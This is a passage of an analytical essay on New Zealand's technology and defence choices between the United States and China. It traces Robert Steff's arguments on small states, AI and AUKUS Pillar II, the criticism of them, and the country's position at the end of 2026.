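Washington's own approach, Pax Silica, is a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had done so by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The first seven included Singapore and Israel but not New Zealand. In June 2026 Washington invited New Zealand to a summit, but only as an observer and on condition that it endorse a joint statement in favour of "pro-growth" AI regulation. In a briefing published as MFAT's *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), officials from the foreign and business ministries recommended accepting. The ministers' decision is left blank in the published copy.

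Steff's forecast needs adjusting here. New Zealand shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership, yet by June 2026 India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined Pax Silica before it. Political support seems to matter less than he expected, and money, minerals, energy or factories seem to matter more. Members' privileges are also still fairly modest. At the June summit, the American official Jacob Helberg announced a planned "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI supply-chain goods, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

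Access to AI models may become the more important privilege. According to the briefing, Washington had recently moved to limit access to the most advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and New Zealand would probably rely on American models because American technology is already used throughout its economy. Officials saw the summit partly as a chance to discuss early access.

### What New Zealand can still buy

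New Zealand made its clearest choice between suppliers before Steff wrote the NZUS Council paper. In November 2018, its communications security agency, the GCSB, rejected a plan by Spark, the country's largest carrier, to use Huawei equipment in its 5G network, citing "a significant network security risk". The minister responsible, Andrew Little, said the decision was about the technology, not the supplier's nationality. In older networks, operators could keep a supplier away from the most sensitive parts, but Little argued that in 5G every component could give access to the whole network. 9DASHLINE's *The tech test* notes that Little would not disclose the specific concerns. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much those concerns depended on Huawei being Chinese. The carriers turned to the European companies Nokia and Ericsson.

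Outside sensitive networks, New Zealanders can use both Chinese and American technology. They can buy Chinese phones and computers, and any company can download a Chinese open-weight AI model. American chips are also available. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Sharon AI seals USD $1.32 billion cloud deal in NZ* that in July 2026 the cloud company Sharon AI, which uses Nvidia processors, signed a five-year, US$1.32 billion contract to serve an unnamed AI laboratory from New Zealand. The public doesn't seem to expect a future with American technology alone. Smith (2026) reported in *New Zealanders see China's technological advancement as key to their future* that, in a November 2025 poll of 1,016 New Zealanders, 51% thought China would matter more to the country's future over the next ten years than the United States would.

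This is much closer to more of the same than to a technological Cold War. Asia Media Centre's *James Laurenceson debates great power competition* reports the Australian economist's view that less dramatic risks, such as weakening Chinese demand, matter more to New Zealand exporters than a forced choice between Washington and Beijing. His point is fair for beef farmers but less reassuring for technology companies, because American products increasingly come with conditions about who may use them. Under the November 2026 rule, a New Zealand data centre would need an American licence to rent a large block of restricted Nvidia chips to a Chinese customer.

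In October 2025 New Zealand also introduced new export controls on certain electronics, computers and materials-processing technology, alongside what MFAT's *Update to the New Zealand Strategic Goods List October 2025* (2025) calls "like-minded countries". The law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, in *Navigating export controls*, advises exporters to check more carefully who their customers are and what they will do with the goods. A small software or electronics firm may find it simpler to turn down a Chinese order than to make those checks, even when the sale would be legal.

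## What does Steff think small states should do?

In 2018 Steff was more hopeful about small states than about the great powers. He thought AI could make a country like New Zealand richer and more useful to its friends. By 2023 he was mainly worried that such a country would lose access to advanced technology unless it moved closer to Washington.

### The opportunity he saw in 2018

In the May blog post, Steff argued that some areas of technology cost little to enter. A country could write algorithms or build cyber capabilities without the enormous military industry that earlier weapons required. He thought small states, which have little power to shape their surroundings alone, lacked only political will and awareness of the opportunity.

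His most practical suggestion was a "market survey" of New Zealand's partners. Officials would find out which tools the United States or Australia wanted but had no time to develop, and New Zealand would build some of them. He also expected small forces to adopt new equipment faster than large ones. New Zealand could test it in the field, work out how best to use it and share the lessons. This would give a country with few ships and aircraft something to offer its protectors.

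In his interview with Asia Media Centre, Steff said New Zealand could become a world leader in AI applications. The country had once imported new machinery over vast distances, but he said AI would be on sale internationally almost immediately, and that some of the most innovative American AI companies had only a few employees. He thought New Zealand's living standards and stable politics would attract foreign specialists, though the country would also have to spend more on research and teach AI in schools.

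The 2018 texts remain the best evidence of Steff's reasoning. His later chapter on small states isn't freely available, and in *Line of Defence* he said only that the book looks at how states like New Zealand are adjusting to new technology.

That reasoning works much better for using AI than for building the most capable models, where a team of a few people can't compete. Companies may spend a trillion dollars or more on AI data centres in 2027, roughly four times New Zealand's annual economic output. Even the Sharon AI contract will bring the country only a tiny share of the computing power that money would buy.

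Using a model is far cheaper. A New Zealand agency can pay for an American model as it uses it, or download an open-weight one, adapt it with local data and run it on its own machines. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so the agency would lose little by choosing one. It could easily build the software that Steff discussed with Burton for sorting messages after an earthquake. Steff's claim about "AI applications" has therefore held up fairly well.

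However, low costs also help larger countries with more engineers, so New Zealand gains an advantage only if it moves faster than they do. Steff offered little evidence that it would. His warning on RNZ about the military's lack of readiness suggests that it would not, and a force that is slow to adopt AI makes a poor testing ground for its allies. Buying AI also leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers and the governments that regulate them.

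### The strategic triangle

Hedging means keeping working ties with both rivals without depending on or openly opposing either. Balancing means building up one's own forces or joining with others to counter a threatening state. Steff and Dodd-Parr (2019), in *Examining the immanent dilemma of small states in the Asia-Pacific*, found that New Zealand had a mixed strategy. It was not neutral, because it aligned closely with Washington, but it stayed non-aligned on some regional security issues.

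Steff and Francesca Dodd-Parr, then a doctoral candidate, described a "strategic triangle" between New Zealand, the United States and China, in which a change in one relationship affects the other two. When US–China relations are good, New Zealand can rely on the United States for security and sell milk powder to China. When they worsen, each power has more reason to demand New Zealand's support and can use the security or trade it provides as leverage. New Zealand has little influence over the US–China relationship, so it comes under more pressure than it can exert.

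Nicholas Ross Smith calls New Zealand's approach since the late 2000s asymmetrical hedging, because the country expanded its trade with China while remaining firmly within the American-led security system. The arrangement is hard to adjust because Chinese customers can't replace American military support, and the United States can't easily replace the Chinese market.

Steff and Dodd-Parr also surveyed New Zealand's strategic studies specialists before the 2016 American election, and published the results in *New Zealand's Relations with the US and China* (2018). Dynon reported that most respondents expected US–China relations to worsen over the next decade, and that a third thought a major crisis was likely. One respondent compared New Zealand's middle path to "straddling a barbed wire fence while standing on ice blocks".

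Steff told Dynon that most New Zealand academics did not expect the country to have to pick a side soon. He was less confident, and thought either the United States or China might ask New Zealand to choose during a crisis, despite its distance from the likely flashpoints. He also warned that China might restrict New Zealand's trade to frighten its larger trading partners. To guard against this, he recommended finding more export markets, which he considered worthwhile even in good times.

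### From caution to alignment

Steff already saw limits to hedging in June 2018. Writing about Chinese influence in the South Pacific, he said New Zealand would need to work more closely with Australia and reach out to countries such as Japan and the United States. Beijing might see this as containment and punish New Zealand, but he thought that risk "may eventually become unavoidable".

He was more cautious in the Line of Defence interview of late 2020. Asked how New Zealand might ease tensions between the great powers, he said the country could help if they invited it to act as an intermediary, but that claiming special expertise would be "presumptuous". He said that if New Zealand wanted that role, it should first fund a peace research institute like the one in Oslo, an idea he credited to the former defence minister Wayne Mapp. He warned that overt involvement could lead either power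 to push New Zealand into positions that antagonised the other.

In the same interview, Steff mentioned, without recommending it, talk of turning the Quad, an informal forum of the United States, Japan, Australia and India, into an alliance like NATO that might eventually include New Zealand. But he was already impatient with New Zealand's habit of praising its foreign policy as "independent", a word that "means a different thing to everyone, and therefore means nothing".

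At the Otago Foreign Policy School, an annual conference, he was more conciliatory. He spoke of "strategic liberalism" and "smart appeasement", and suggested New Zealand as a neutral venue for talks. Hosting talks requires less expertise than mediating, so the suggestion was compatible with his earlier caution. Appeasement, which normally means making concessions to avoid conflict, is harder to reconcile with his later case for AUKUS.

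### The case for AUKUS Pillar II

Steff probably made that case most fully in his 2024 journal article, *The strategic case for New Zealand to join AUKUS Pillar 2*. The most complete version that anyone can read is *The Strategic Case for New Zealand to Join AUKUS*, published in The Diplomat in April 2023. By then, New Zealand's Labour government had suggested it might seek access to Pillar II, and most public reaction had been hostile.

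He began with interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to work together. For example, if Australian and American ships used AI to combine their sensor readings into one picture of the surrounding sea, a New Zealand ship without compatible equipment could not add to it or act on it quickly. Steff argued that such gaps would make New Zealand's forces a liability to their partners, even in disaster relief. The country's wider security ties would then weaken, and it might eventually lose its place in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

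He also made an economic argument for joining Pillar II. AI was becoming essential to modern industry, and he feared that New Zealand's living standards would fall further behind those of its peers if it refused. He thought membership would also protect its future access to technology, since a country that adopts American or Chinese systems tends to need later upgrades from the same source. The offer to join, he thought, might not last.

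His Lowy Institute article from the following month put more weight on deterrence. AUKUS was meant to make the use of force riskier for China, and New Zealand could add a little to that effort. As Australia's ally, New Zealand would also have to help if Australia were attacked, so its forces should prepare for that.

Steff acknowledged in The Diplomat that joining could severely damage trade with China, which took about 30% of New Zealand's exports. But if a new cold war was under way, he wrote, "it might pay to bet on the most powerful and dynamic side", meaning the United States and Australia.

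The point about military compatibility is his strongest. The prediction about Five Eyes is much weaker, since Canada belongs to Five Eyes but not AUKUS. The economic argument is also doubtful, because Pillar II concerns military technology, and New Zealand companies can buy commercial AI without it. American controls could one day restrict that access, but joining Pillar II would not necessarily prevent this.

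### Did he change his mind?

Steff's own explanation is that China's behaviour changed. In *Strategic competition in the South Pacific and its implications for New Zealand*, Steff (2023) wrote that New Zealand had considered China a potential security partner in the region only a few years earlier. China then signed a security agreement with Solomon Islands in April 2022 and sought an agreement with ten island countries that would have covered policing and cyber security. He feared the South Pacific could become a "shatterbelt", a divided region where great powers compete for advantage.

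He wanted New Zealand to pool resources with the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, France and India, and to direct the effort towards the islands' own needs, including environmental and economic ones. But he wanted it to tell Beijing that New Zealand's response would depend on China's conduct. He thought there was still time for all sides to step back.

He saw a similar change in government policy. His 2024 *Pacific Review* article on the subject has the same title as a talk he gave in Wellington in November 2023, and the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs outlined his argument when it announced the talk. He argued that from 2010 New Zealand practised "pre-balancing" by strengthening ties with Washington in case it needed them. It then moved to active balancing by buying advanced aircraft, cooperating in space and joining naval manoeuvres. Defence documents published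 in August 2023 pointed to a second period of preparation. Steff still called the overall strategy asymmetric hedging because New Zealand was also trying to manage its relationship with China.

Changing circumstances therefore explain much of the shift in his advice, but he also came to weigh the risk of Chinese retaliation differently. In 2020 he treated it as a reason to keep a low profile, and by 2023 as something New Zealand might have to accept. The 2018 article on the Pacific suggests he had long expected to come to that view.

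He may also have argued more strongly for AUKUS because few others in New Zealand were doing so. He had complained in 2020 that the country's scholars avoided taking clear positions, and he ended the Diplomat article by calling AUKUS one option among several and inviting debate. But he was still making the case for Pillar II in early 2025, in The Business of Tech podcast episode *NZ risks 'riding cavalry into battle against tanks' without Aukus*.

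### The case against joining

Some critics think joining would weaken New Zealand's influence in the Pacific. Sinclair (2025) argues in *Why New Zealand should not join AUKUS Pillar II* that the country would jeopardise what sets it apart from the larger English-speaking powers there. *Problems with Pillar Two, identity*, in the Otago Daily Times, adds that the AUKUS members have put containing China ahead of the security concerns of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body. Steff's emphasis on the islands' needs partly answers these critics, but it doesn't show that island governments would welcome New Zealand's membership.

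Steff concedes that the threat of retaliation is real, and RNZ (2025) reports that China has warned New Zealand against joining. In *Should New Zealand Join AUKUS Pillar II?* (2024), Woodward objected that nobody had publicly calculated the possible damage to trade or the cost of the technology. This is also a fair criticism of Steff's bet. He says which side he expects to be stronger, but without an estimate of the likely losses, it is hard to tell whether the bet is good.

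The benefits are uncertain too. RNZ quoted the Pentagon's innovation board as calling Pillar II "still nascent" and short of committed funding, though that assessment came before major moves to loosen American restrictions on sharing military technology. New Zealand's existing ties with Australia may also be enough. A 2024 analysis in The Conversation noted that their alliance had survived disagreements over nuclear weapons, the invasion of Iraq and relations with China. Steff could reply that incompatible equipment harms an alliance more than political differences do, but New Zealand could make its equipment compatible through direct arrangements with Australia.

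In the 2024 article, Steff disagrees with other critics who doubt that New Zealand has much to contribute. He does not specify in the abstract which capabilities he had in mind, but he may have meant the niche tools and field trials he proposed in 2018.

The military uses of AI raise a different objection. In 2023, Moses and Troath asked in *AUKUS is already trialling autonomous weapons systems* where New Zealand's policy on such weapons was. Critics in AUT's *New details on early AUKUS talks* say that Pillar II technologies, including AI, are already helping to modernise American and British nuclear command systems. That is awkward for New Zealand, which has a strong anti-nuclear policy, even if Pillar II itself involves no nuclear weapons.

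In the 2018 blog post, Steff suggested that New Zealand work out where it could lead on international regulation. Membership might give New Zealand a voice in how its partners use AI, but would also make it harder to stay out of uses it opposed. Steff does not discuss what small states should do in his articles for The Diplomat and the Lowy Institute, and the abstract of the 2024 article doesn't mention it.

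Steff's approach also depends on the United States remaining committed to the region. In his review of *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*, Rolfe suggested that the second Trump administration might accept a Chinese sphere of influence there, though he thought shifting cooperation on particular issues was more likely. In either case, New Zealand could face the consequences of choosing a side without getting reliable support in return. Chatham House's *New Zealand should rethink its pivot towards the US* (2025) argues for keeping more strategic autonomy.

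### Advice for other Indo-Pacific states

Steff's advice to the rest of the region is more general. According to Rolfe, the main thesis of the 2024 book is that every Indo-Pacific state should prepare for the effects of US–China competition and adopt a comprehensive strategy. Steff cites Singapore as a small state that "punches above its weight" because it lets the US Navy use its facilities. He pays little attention to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which is not a military alliance. Rolfe thinks Steff is too dismissive of it, and notes that what works for New Zealand will not necessarily work in Southeast Asia.

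### New Zealand's position at the end of 2026

New Zealand has not joined Pillar II. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II* (2025), a briefing from July 2025, updated ministers and recommended next steps. The ministry released it that September with parts withheld. In February, Macaulay (2026) wrote in *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS* that the government was strengthening its security partnerships and expanding its military capabilities while still saying it was only assessing membership.

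New Zealand is also considering closer defence ties outside AUKUS. Tukaki (2026) reported in July 2026, in *New Zealand Eyes Pacific Defence Alliance With Fiji And Australia*, that New Zealand would begin talks on joining a new alliance between Fiji and Australia. This resembles the cooperation with Pacific partners that Steff recommended in 2023. Joining would bring New Zealand closer to Australia without requiring it to join Pillar II.

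New Zealand's main parties now disagree about AUKUS. Labour floated joining Pillar II while in government, but its leader, Chris Hipkins, later ruled out both pillars in the party's *A Labour Government Will Not Join AUKUS*.

There has been no sign of a decision on Pillar II since the November 2026 election. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon's centre-right coalition won 65 seats, one short of a majority (The Jerusalem Post, *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*), and he remains in office as caretaker. On 29 November he held talks with the centrist Opportunity Party (The Straits Times, *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong*, 2026). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year.
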